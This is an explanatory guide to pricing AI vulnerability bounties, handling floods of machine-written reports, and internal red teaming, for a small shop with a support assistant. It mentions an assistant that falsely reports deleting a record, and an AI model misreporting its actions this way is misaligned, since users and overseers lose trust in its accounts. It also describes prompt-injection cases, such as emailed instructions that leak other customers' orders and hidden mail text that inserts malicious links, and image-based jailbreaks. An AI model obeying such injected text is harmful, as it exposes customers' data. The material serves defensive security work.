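Pogorelec reports that OpenAI engineers use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, in what OpenAI calls its Defense Factory. A small company could also have a model rewrite each reported email in many ways and test a proposed repair against the variants. Chen and colleagues' adapted injections show that old attacks alone are a weak test, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. The shop should also invite the original researcher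 to attack the repaired assistant, since that person already knows where it failed.

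## What to pay for AI vulnerabilities

The shop now knows that the leak is real and how to repair it, so it has to decide how much to pay the researcher. The large companies could pay anything from nothing to $30,000 for a flaw like this. Much of the difference comes from what each company bases its payments on, which may be the type of flaw, the harm it does, the product it affects or the quality of the report.

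### Microsoft's grid

Microsoft sets rewards for Copilot, its consumer assistant, by flaw type, severity and report quality. The grid has 14 flaw types, and awards run from $250 to $30,000. Low-severity flaws earn nothing. These four rows matter most for an assistant that leaks data. Each range runs from the award for a low-quality report to the award for a high-quality one:

| Flaw type | Critical | Important | Moderate |
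|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $10,000 to $30,000 | $10,000 to $20,000 | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $6,000 to $20,000 | $2,000 to $10,000 | $500 to $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $4,000 to $12,000 | $2,000 to $6,000 | $500 to $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $2,000 to $8,000 | $1,250 to $4,000 | $250 to $1,000 |

Quality can outweigh severity. A well-written report of an important access-control flaw earns $10,000, while a poor report of a critical one earns $6,000.

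The shop's leak would fit three of these rows. The attacker manipulates the model's response, which falls under inference manipulation, Microsoft's category for prompt injection. The result is information disclosure. The cause an engineer can fix is improper access control, because the lookup tool returns anyone's order. With a high-quality report, the same critical flaw would earn $8,000, $12,000 or $20,000, depending on the row.

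When a submission qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the highest, so the researcher would get $20,000 rather than the three awards' total of $40,000. The rule also helps researchers who chose a poor label, if Microsoft's staff check the other rows. But Microsoft still decides which rows apply, so researchers have an incentive to present a prompt injection as an access-control failure, which could earn them $12,000 more.

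That incentive is partly useful because it encourages researchers to look for the permission behind the injection, but it also invites disputes about vocabulary. Because the rule covers a single submission, someone could report the injection and the permission separately, although a company that treats reports with the same fix as duplicates would catch this.

The $30,000 reward for code injection can also delay reports. A researcher who has already demonstrated a leak may keep looking for a way to run code before reporting anything, and customers remain exposed in the meantime. A small programme can avoid most of this by setting one price for each severity level, whatever the type of flaw.

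### Google, 0DIN and Adobe

Google's AI programme bases its rewards mainly on the effect of an attack and the product in which it happens. According to SecurityWeek, flagship products include AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. Standard products include AI Studio and Jules, and a third tier covers most other integrations. Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. For an attack that steals sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in either. In the third tier, the maximum for either kind of attack is $10,000.

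Google pays much less for less serious effects. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for helping phishers or stealing a model. The $30,000 top reward includes multipliers, which Google also uses in its other programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A single panel checks each report against both the abuse and security tables and pays the higher amount.

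Mozilla's 0DIN, which buys flaws in other companies' products, also prices flaws in AI applications by their effect. It offers $1,000 to $5,000 for making an application disclose data, $2,500 to $7,500 for making it change data, and $5,000 to $15,000 for making it run code or commands. These effects can overlap, as flaw types do. The top band includes network requests to an attacker's infrastructure, so a researcher could argue that emailing stolen data to the attacker's mail server belongs there rather than in the band for disclosing data.

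Mozilla pays more for reports of attacks that change data than for attacks that disclose it, as Google does for its flagship products. The shop might do the opposite, because it can restore an altered order from a backup but can't undo the leak of a customer's address.

Adobe has added an "AI Bonus Tier" to its ordinary rewards. The most serious critical flaws in listed AI features, such as Acrobat's assistant and the Firefly image models, earn up to $15,000. Adobe says the higher rates reflect the skill this research takes. It also publishes the attack scenarios it is most interested in and a list of AI-specific exclusions, which probably saves researchers wasted work.

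Paying more for AI flaws is reasonable when a company needs specialists to look at something new. It is odd as a permanent rule, because a customer whose data leaks through an AI assistant is no worse off than one whose data leaks through an ordinary web page. The company would do better to pay the same for flaws that do the same harm, and add a bonus for the first few months after it launches an AI feature.

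### OpenAI's two price lists

OpenAI pays for safety flaws and security flaws through separate programmes. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the safety programme paid up to $7,500 when it opened in March 2026, while the security programme paid up to $100,000.

The gap has mattered more since OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000. Exceptional critical findings can still earn a base of $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI multiplies the base for high-quality reports and pays larger bonuses in the higher tiers of its five-tier loyalty scheme.

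OpenAI's safety list covers hijacked agents, but reports of access to data beyond a user's permissions go to its security programme. If OpenAI's staff treated a leak like the shop's as that kind of access and rated it critical, the maximum base reward would rise from $7,500 to $30,000. Researchers can't easily predict how staff will classify such a leak, so a company with two reward lists should do as Google does and pay the higher amount when both apply.

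On the safety list, the shop's leak would earn nothing, because its 8% success rate is below OpenAI's 50% threshold. Improving an attack's success rate from 49% to 50% may raise the reward from nothing to thousands of dollars. A researcher with an 8% attack therefore has good reason to keep it private for weeks while improving it, or to offer it elsewhere. 0DIN, for example, includes OpenAI's browser, Atlas, on its list of applications, and its price bands set no minimum success rate.

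A company would do better to pay immediately for an attack that works 8% of the time, then add a fixed sum if the same researcher later makes it more reliable. That way, the company would hear about the flaw early and still learn how bad it can get.

### Rewards with an end date

Some of the highest prices for AI flaws have been available only briefly. At an invitation-only hacking event in March and April 2025, Microsoft doubled its Copilot award for prompt injections that stole a user's data without any action by the user. It added at least 50% to awards for other important or critical Copilot flaws. For nine days, it also offered $50,000 to the first participant who could read the conversation history of one designated account.

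That prize is a good model for rewarding the discovery of flaws that appear only some of the time. The shop could pay a fixed prize to whoever first makes the assistant reveal the order number in a designated test account. The target is known in advance, so nobody needs to touch a real customer's data. A single success is enough proof, so the shop doesn't need a reproduction threshold.

The following year's event had its own bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work and school accounts, which ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and paid only event participants. In Microsoft's award table, moderate flaws earned nothing and critical information disclosure earned at most $8,000, compared with $12,000 for consumer Copilot. The lower award is hard to justify, because a leak of company mail seems at least as serious as a leak of personal chats.

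Microsoft does not name a successor on that programme's web page. The standing Copilot bounty covers only products tested with a personal account, so a researcher who now finds a similar flaw in the business version may have to rely on the Standard Award Policy, which pays at most $5,000. A vendor's highest advertised award is therefore a poor guide to what a flaw would earn today.

Temporary bonuses can also delay reports. Google promises in its *Bonus Awards Rules* to announce the targets, dates and amounts in advance, and a 50% bonus turns a $1,000 award into $1,500. Someone who finds a flaw a week before the bonus period starts could gain by waiting. The risk of losing the whole bounty to another reporter discourages this, but less so when few people could find the flaw.

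As a partial remedy, OpenAI applied its new November ranges to reports still awaiting an award, and it is paying the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. A company planning a bonus month could extend the bonus to reports from the month before, so that researchers don't lose money by reporting early.

### What the shop's leak would earn

The table shows the base reward each company would pay if it had built the shop's assistant and accepted the researcher's excellent report as a critical flaw. The amounts exclude multipliers and loyalty bonuses.

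| Scheme | How the company might classify the leak | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Copilot | Inference manipulation | $8,000 |
| | Information disclosure | $12,000 |
| | Improper access control | $20,000 |
| Google, flagship or standard product | Theft of sensitive data | Up to $15,000 |
| Google, other product | Theft of sensitive data | Up to $10,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agent, 8% success rate | Nothing |
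| | Hijacked agent, 50% or more | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security | Access beyond permissions in a core product | Up to $30,000 |
| Adobe, AI Bonus Tier | Critical flaw in a listed AI feature | Up to $15,000 |
| 0DIN | Disclosure of data | $1,000 to $5,000 |

Most of these amounts are maximums, and the companies have far more customers to protect than the shop does. The table is more useful as a warning about how a flaw is classified, because at both Microsoft and OpenAI the classification alone changes the reward by more than the shop is likely to pay for any flaw.

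### Do higher rewards bring better reports?

The best evidence comes from Google's main bounty programme, which raised its top rewards in July 2024. The maximum for the most sensitive targets (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024.

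After the rewards increased in July 2024, Google received reports of about 13 more valid flaws a month, a rise of roughly 37%. This doesn't prove that the money caused the rise, because reports might have been increasing anyway. When Wang and colleagues compared the trends before and after the change, the estimated jump in the total could easily have been chance, but the jump in Tier 0 flaws, about 2.3 a month, was statistically significant. Two other Google programmes that kept their rewards unchanged showed no significant rise in any type of flaw.

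Higher pay mostly changed who did the difficult work. The number of new researchers stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive, and veterans found more of the Tier 0 flaws than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers are either professionals, who go where the pay is good, or incidental researchers, who come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make writing the report worthwhile.

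Wang and colleagues also calculated elasticities. An elasticity here is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment:

| Kind of flaw | Flaws per month | Average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 (+55%) | $2,292 → $7,558 (+230%) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptional reports | 1.50 → 4.67 (+211%) | $5,064 → $13,017 (+157%) | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

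For Tier 0 flaws the elasticity was 7.24, but the interval runs from 2 to 32, so the exact figure means little.

The severity row shows how expensive a general price increase can be. Google's monthly bill for high and critical flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, while the number of flaws rose by 5.45 a month. Each additional flaw cost about $17,100, because Google also paid more for the flaws it would have received anyway. The average payment may have risen partly because flaws within the same severity band were more valuable, so the calculation probably overstates the cost of the price rise itself. It still supports raising only the top prices, as Google did.

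None of this is direct evidence about AI features, because Google handled AI flaws in its Abuse programme at the time, one of the two programmes whose rewards did not change. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 partly to avoid the effects of AI bug-hunting tools, which spread in 2025. These tools may have made researchers more responsive to rewards, since one person can now search many products at once, or may only have increased the number of weak reports. Wang and colleagues knew of no other large programme that raised its rewards during the period they analysed, so some of Google's new talent may have come from competitors, and each company may gain less if they all raise rewards together.

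### Outcome, technique, effort or a fixed pool

**Paying by outcome** suits an open programme best. Researchers can predict the reward from the harm they demonstrate, and the company doesn't have to revise its price list whenever someone invents a new kind of injection. The weakness is that the reward depends on what the assistant can access, so an ingenious attack on an assistant with few permissions earns little, even if it would cause serious harm elsewhere. The shop can accept this because it is buying protection for its own customers. Outcome pricing also tempts people to demonstrate more harm than necessary, so the rules should pay the full reward for one invented order and nothing extra for a hundred.

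**Paying by technique** makes more sense for a company that trains models. A universal jailbreak can defeat the safeguards in thousands of applications, and the model's maker can use it in training, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic offer tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak that extracts dangerous biological information. The shop can't retrain the model, and it would also have to maintain a list of techniques. Even Microsoft has had trouble keeping such a list stable. In September 2025 it removed "model manipulation" from the Copilot grid to match its own severity classification.

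**Paying for effort** means giving a researcher a grant for a project or a retainer to stay available. The case for this is stronger with AI features than with ordinary software. A bounty pays only for successful attacks, so a month without reports may mean that the assistant is safe or that nobody has tried to attack it. A paid tester can provide a record of, say, 300 failed attempts, which the company needs to check a repair.

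Google plans to offer grants for jailbreak research. OpenAI has funded security research since 2023, and ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* mentions small grants in the form of API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models. Credits are a cheap way to help researchers who have to run an attack hundreds of times. In November 2026 OpenAI also announced a security sprint in which researchers from Cathedral, an outside firm, will work alongside its staff.

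But a grant pays whether or not the work is good, and choosing whom to fund takes time. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company's grant programme reviewed more than a thousand applications in its first two years and funded 28 projects. The shop has nobody to read that many proposals, so it should pay for effort only in small, defined jobs, such as a week of testing before a launch or an attack on a repaired feature for a fixed fee.

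**A campaign pool** is a sum set aside for reports on one feature or during one period. OpenAI plans bonus pools for researchers who test newly launched features. A pool limits the company's costs and draws researchers to a feature when it is least tested. But if the company divides the pool among all valid reports, researchers can't tell what they will earn. A $10,000 pool pays $2,500 per report if there are four and $500 if there are 20. The people who might have found the hardest flaws may not bother. It is fairer to set a price for each severity, publish how much of the pool is left, and announce the end of the campaign before the money runs out.

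Loyalty bonuses are harder to judge. Veterans found many of Google's additional Tier 0 flaws, but they responded to higher payments for those flaws, not to a reward for staying. A loyalty scheme may keep veterans from moving to a competitor, but it may also pay them for work they would have done anyway, while a skilled newcomer starts at the lowest bonus level. A programme with a handful of regular researchers can invite them to test new features early instead.

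### Setting a first budget

The shop can start by setting the bounty for a critical flaw. A professional who values a day at $500 and needs two days to test the assistant puts $1,000 of time into each attempt. If they expect one attempt in three to earn a bounty, it must be about $3,000 to cover their time. A lower bounty will mostly attract incidental researchers.

The shop should pay no more for a report than the expected cost of the harm it prevents. If a leak would cost the shop $60,000 in refunds, legal work and lost customers, and there is a one-in-five chance that criminals would exploit it before staff noticed, the report is worth about $12,000. The lower and upper limits are both rough estimates, but $3,000 falls well between them. The shop might then pay $1,000 for an important flaw and $250 for a moderate one. If the lower limit had exceeded the upper one, the shop should have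 reduced the assistant's permissions instead of paying people to search for leaks.

The number of reports is harder to guess. According to Brown and Jaycox, Google received more than 140 reports on generative AI in just over a year. About one in six led a product team to act, and Google paid more than $50,000, or roughly $2,100 for each report that led to action. The shop is much smaller and has a single assistant, so it might plan for 60 reports and ten valid flaws, of which two are critical, three important and five moderate.

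| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bounties | 2 × $3,000 + 3 × $1,000 + 5 × $250 | $10,250 |
| Reserve for two more critical flaws | 2 × $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Retests by the original researchers | 5 × $300 | $1,500 |
| A hired tester before launch | 5 days × $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Triage | 60 reports × 3 hours × $80 | $14,400 |
| **Total** | | **$37,150** |

If critical flaws arrive independently at an average of two a year, the chance of more than four is about 5%, so the reserve should usually be enough. The average is the least certain part of this estimate. Google's cumulative payments for AI flaws rose from just over $50,000 in December 2024 to more than $430,000 by October 2025, so it paid over seven times as much in those ten months as in the programme's whole first year. That was still small compared with the record $17.1 million Google paid for all kinds of flaws in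 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), but a small company has no such budget to absorb unexpected payouts.

The shop should therefore decide in advance what to do when the money runs out. It could announce a date after which it will not pay for new reports, continue to accept unpaid ones, and honour every award it has already promised. It should also review the prices after three months. If nobody has reported a critical flaw by then, either the assistant is robust or the reward is too low. Another few days of paid testing will show which, and will cost less than a general price rise.

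Triage is the largest item in this budget, and its cost depends on how many reports arrive, whether or not they are valid. If the number of reports doubled to 120 with the same ten valid flaws, the total would rise to $51,550 without making the shop any safer. GitHub has split its programme into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

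## Handling a flood of machine-written reports

The shop budgeted for 60 reports a year, but anyone with a language model can now write that many in an afternoon. These reports aren't limited to flaws in AI features, since a language model can also write up the missing check on the old order page. People can also find flaws in AI features by hand, such as the assistant's leak. But a company that invites reports about an AI feature should expect machine-written ones, and they are harder to dismiss than machine-written reports about other features.

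A false report costs almost nothing to write but $240 to check, by the shop's own estimate of three hours at $80 an hour. Triaging a single Chrome report used to take from 5 minutes to more than 30, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* recounts how engineers at the security firm Sophos spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce a vivid report that turned out to be a complete fabrication.

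Intermittent flaws take longer to check, because an engineer may need dozens or even hundreds of failed attempts to reproduce one before doubting the report. Models also produce convincing evidence of breaches that never happened. The shop's assistant might generate a message that it has deleted a record when it has no tool for deleting anything. If a researcher pastes that transcript into another model and asks for a vulnerability report, the model will probably write one.

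Most reports were invalid long before machines began writing them. Since December 2017, Sophos has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions, or about 19%. The new problem is volume. Lee (2026), HackerOne's vice-president of operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the company received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Public programmes have suffered more than private ones because anyone can submit to them.

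### curl after it stopped paying

The best-documented case is curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. The project paid bounties from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, describes ending them as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

LWN reports that Stenberg had first tried gentler measures. He asked reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

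In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without offering bounties. By April junk reports were no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all were written with some help from AI. Of these reports, 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024.

Ending the payments probably helped, because people could no longer profit from a lucky guess. But curl stopped paying just as the tools improved. HackerOne dates the surge in AI-driven reports to February, when more advanced models came out, so better models may explain much of the rise in quality.

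The valid reports then became a burden too. In June curl was receiving more than one report a day and had thirteen CVEs waiting for its next release, a record for the project, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. No emergency followed, though *What the bliss taught us* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, says they could not yet know whether attackers had gained anything. The backlog they feared did not arrive either. They received seven reports in the first week of August and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

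The relief was short. Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, where outsiders can help to assess them. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that over 90% of submissions in recent years had quickly proved to be below high severity. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. The shop can't copy this, because a public report of a working injection would show strangers how to attack a live service that holds customers' addresses.

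### Why the Internet Bug Bounty and Google cut back

The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund and HackerOne runs, paused new submissions in spring 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in open-source software, with about 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne said it paused submissions because AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. This differs from curl's complaint in January. Even a programme that received only valid reports could have this problem, and better filters would not solve it.

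In March 2026, the team that runs Google's open-source bounty programme began to require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in Google's automated testing service OSS-Fuzz, because some AI-generated reports contained invented details or described bugs with little security impact (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). This did not solve the problem, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under the programme, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

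The pause is partial. Google still accepts reports about the programme's supply chain and will assess every report it received before October. According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), flaws in open-source projects closely tied to Google's AI products go to the separate AI programme. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

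Google instead changed what it pays for Chrome bugs. By March 2026 it had received more bug reports than in the whole of 2025. That spring it cut the base reward for a memory-safety flaw to $500 and dropped bonuses it had introduced a year earlier. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* cites researchers who said some rewards fell to a tenth of their former level. Google argued that AI had made long write-ups effortless and that its own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix, so it wanted short reports that prove the bug exists. It also wanted outsiders to find what its internal tools miss. Those tools were finding many bugs. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined.

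On 13 October Google partly reversed the cuts, raising the base reward to $2,000 and offering up to $20,000 for flaws that let an attacker write chosen data into memory (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). The new rates also apply to reports submitted after 30 April that are still awaiting evaluation. Gangwar gives no reason for the reversal. Google may have found that $500 drove away people it wanted to keep, and OpenAI's higher rewards a month later suggest that companies still compete for them.

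### GitHub's new rules

GitHub kept its programme open and changed it in two steps. In May 2026 it began to require a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, so a report that only describes what a flaw "could lead to" is now incomplete. GitHub welcomes AI tools but holds researchers responsible for checking the output. If a valid report leads to a change in code or documentation but shows no significant security impact, the researcher gets GitHub merchandise instead of money. This is a sensible way to thank researchers while leaving little profit in mass-producing trivial findings.

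In July GitHub replaced its price ranges with fixed rates and created a permanent invitation-only tier. The new rates apply to reports made from 27 July. Researchers qualify for the private tier by reaching any one of four totals. The last column shows how much less they earn on those findings than a member would:

| Severity | Public rate | Private rate | Findings needed to qualify | Pay lost while qualifying |
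|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $5,250 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $22,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $30,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 | $20,000 or more |

Fixed rates prevent arguments about where in a range a report belongs. GitHub's private tier is meant to reward depth over volume, but the easiest way to qualify is to collect seven low-severity findings. Worse, someone who already has a critical flaw could earn at least $20,000 more by qualifying with minor findings before reporting it. GitHub could remove this incentive to delay by paying the private rate for the findings that qualify a researcher.

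GitHub also set a minimum Signal, HackerOne's score for the quality of a researcher's past reports. Newcomers who don't yet meet it can submit up to four initial reports.

### Whom the limits keep out

One objection to all these measures is that people who use AI also find serious flaws. In October 2026 Google paid the security company XBOW a record $250,000 for a full-chain Chrome exploit, which combines flaws to break out of the browser. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that XBOW's researchers built it in six days with an OpenAI model. Chrome 156, released that month, fixed six critical flaws. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) credits one to a researcher working with Claude and another to OpenAI's Codex Security. Anthropic's OSS Scanner found one of curl's worst flaws in years, and the maintainers confirmed it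 within hours.

Even a good scanner's findings need human review. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se, curl's maintainers checked 45 findings from that scanner and judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining finding was backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

These projects would therefore have lost some of their best reports if they had banned AI, and curl's experience suggests that nobody could enforce a ban. XBOW and Anthropic would pass almost any entry test, but capable newcomers might not. Most reports to curl come from people reporting to the project for the first time, according to *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se. That doesn't show how many of the *valid* reports come from newcomers, which a programme would need to know before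 setting a threshold.

Four submissions are enough for a careful newcomer to file at least one valid report. Someone whose reports are valid 60% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing with all four. At curl's overall rate of about 16%, the chance is about 50%. AI features make invalid reports more likely even from skilled people, because the rules are new and differ between companies. For example, a newcomer who misjudges GitHub's rule on content that users choose to trust uses up one of the four attempts on an out-of-scope report.

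### What each filter costs an honest reporter

| Filter | Cost to an honest reporter | Who may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation threshold | Few chances until a report succeeds | Newcomers, including experts from other fields |
| Deposit | Money at risk and a payment to arrange | People with little money, or who want no reward |
| Automated reproduction | Time spent preparing a test that a machine can run | People who noticed a flaw by accident |
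| Private tier | Lower pay before an invitation | Professionals who can earn more elsewhere |

A reputation threshold burdens everyone except regular researchers. It also works only if accounts are hard to replace. HackerOne now requires identity verification before anyone submits to a bounty programme, which makes it harder for a banned person to return under another name but also deters people with good reasons to stay anonymous. These people can still report a flaw if the company runs an unpaid disclosure programme, which HackerOne leaves open to everyone.

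Deposits discourage guessing by making it unprofitable. Suppose a machine-written report has a one-in-200 chance of winning $1,000. It is worth $5 to the sender on average, so the sender would lose money if the company took a $10 deposit and kept it when the report was invalid. A researcher who is right four times in five would lose an average of only $2 per report, against an expected reward of $800. But sending $10 across borders can be a nuisance, and customers shouldn't have to pay to warn a company about a leak. The company would also gain by rejecting reports, so it should return the deposit for any honest mistake and give the rest to charity.

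Automated reproduction is the fairest of the four because it tests the claim instead of the person. Google's system for Chrome first removes spam and duplicates, then runs the researcher's demonstration on the affected versions, adds details such as severity, and sends the bug to the right engineer. Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month. Sophos favours a similar system, but warns that demanding more proof conflicts with the usual advice to stop at the first sign of a flaw, before touching anyone's data. Researchers need a safe place to gather that proof, which the shop's paired test accounts provide.

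The method needs adapting for an AI feature, because a system that replayed the email about leaked orders only once would reject a valid report 92% of the time. HackerOne's agents already process close to half of its reports, closing those that are clearly spam, duplicates or otherwise not actionable. Lee writes that the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, and that a person reviews a closed report if the researcher comments on it. A programme for AI flaws should insist on that right of appeal, because an intermittent flaw can look just like a false claim.

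A private tier does little to keep junk reports out of the public queue, but it gets proven researchers faster answers when that queue is long. The shop is too small to need one.

The company can filter reports most easily by checking them against its own log. If the report form requires the ID of the AI's reply and the leaked order number, a script can check both within seconds. The script rejects fabricated reports and accepts a genuine one even if the attack never works again. Reports without these details should go into a slower queue for a person to read, since a customer who is shown a stranger's order by accident won't have a test account.

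## What internal red teams must test and which skills they need

Most of the shop's bug bounty reports will arrive after the assistant has gone live, and they will cover only the flaws that outsiders chose to look for. An internal red team can start before launch, read the source code and logs, and test for failures that happen without an attacker. Microsoft's study of more than 100 AI products, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, describes in detail how one large team does this.

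### Lessons from Microsoft's 100 products

Microsoft's testers describe each finding under five headings. The system is the whole application or model under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. Tactics, techniques and procedures cover the stages of the attack, its methods and the steps to reproduce it. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the resulting harm.

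In their example, an assistant summarises a user's mail. A scammer sends an email with hidden text that makes the assistant show the user a malicious link. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might lead to stolen data or installed malware. Recording the weakness and the impact separately helps because the shop's assistant has the same weakness but can do a different kind of harm, such as leaking an order without anyone clicking on anything.

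The actor in a red-team test can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when someone worked to get it. Bounty programmes mostly pay for attacks, so if the internal team doesn't test for accidents, perhaps nobody will.

The team divides the products it tests into models, which usually run on a cloud service, and systems, which are assistants, plug-ins and other applications with models built in. In 2021 it mostly tested application security. After Microsoft launched its first AI assistant for Bing in February 2023, the team had many more products to test, and more of them connected a model to tools and databases. Testing everything by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that generates attacks, runs them and scores the results.

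The study describes five operations in detail:

| Product | Person imitated | What the team did or found |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Someone seeking help with a crime | The model usually refused typed requests but was much easier to attack through images |
| Language model linked to speech software | Scammer | The team built a demonstration that could hold a spoken conversation and try to persuade a victim |
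| Chatbot | Person in distress | Testers held long conversations about grief, mental health and self-harm |
| Image generator | Ordinary user | Testers generated 50 images per request and recorded the gender of each person shown, to look for stereotypes |
| Video-processing service | Attacker | An outdated component let a malicious file reach the service's internal resources |

The last of these is the most relevant to the shop, because its assistant opens attachments from strangers. The flaw was an old, well-known kind, and Microsoft made a conventional repair by updating the component and cutting it off from the network. Neither involved the model.

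Of the study's eight lessons, the most useful for a small team is to start from the possible harm and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The team can then leave out attacks that depend on abilities the model lacks. More capable models need more testing. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models, the larger ones followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

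Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which typically need full access to the model. In one operation, testers wrote all their prompts by hand and exploited several weaknesses in turn until they could extract private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed the attack, because it depended on functions in the surrounding software.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark puts the same questions to several models, which makes them easy to compare, but it measures only harms already defined. Red teaming takes more human effort but can uncover new harms. Because red teaming is never finished, they recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than it would gain.

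These are a team's conclusions from its own work, not measurements. The study doesn't show how many flaws the operations missed, which a company would most want to know before relying on the same method.

### Does red teaming without stated goals give false assurance?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) accepted that red teaming can be valuable but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". One reason is that companies often don't define what their testers are looking for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the threat model (a statement of who might attack, how, and to what end) as the central design choice because it determines which tests are fair and which outputs count as harmful. Without one, testers could report a clean result after spending a week trying to provoke insults and never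 trying to obtain an order.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the instructions matter. The researchers reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from an open request to make the AI behave badly to a named risk with its own subcategories. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model produced 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran each attack against five target models. Of the 22,500 runs, 20,812 produced usable results.

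Overall, attacks succeeded most often with the broadest instructions, at 18.3%, compared with 17.3% for the most detailed and 16.1% for those of medium detail. The success rate was 21.7% when instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It was 15.1% when instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. On average, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

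The attackers were AI models, so human testers might respond differently. The results for examples and definitions are also weaker than they look, because those features came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. But the main patterns reappeared with a stronger attacking model.

These results count against the simplest version of the criticism, since the attacker found harm even with vague instructions. However, a success rate measures how often attacks work, not the range of harms tested, so a team that reported only the rate for general instructions would know little about the rate for a specific danger. On the largest target model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% of the time when they named one specific danger.

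The criticism is therefore right about clean results. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". Stated goals solve only part of this, because a team with a list of five harms can still miss a sixth. The shop could spend about four-fifths of its testing time on listed harms and the rest on open exploration, and report the two separately. It should keep the instructions with the results. Somebody else can check a claim such as "No order leaked in 600 attempts on version 4.1", but not "the red team found no serious problems".

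### A test plan for the support assistant

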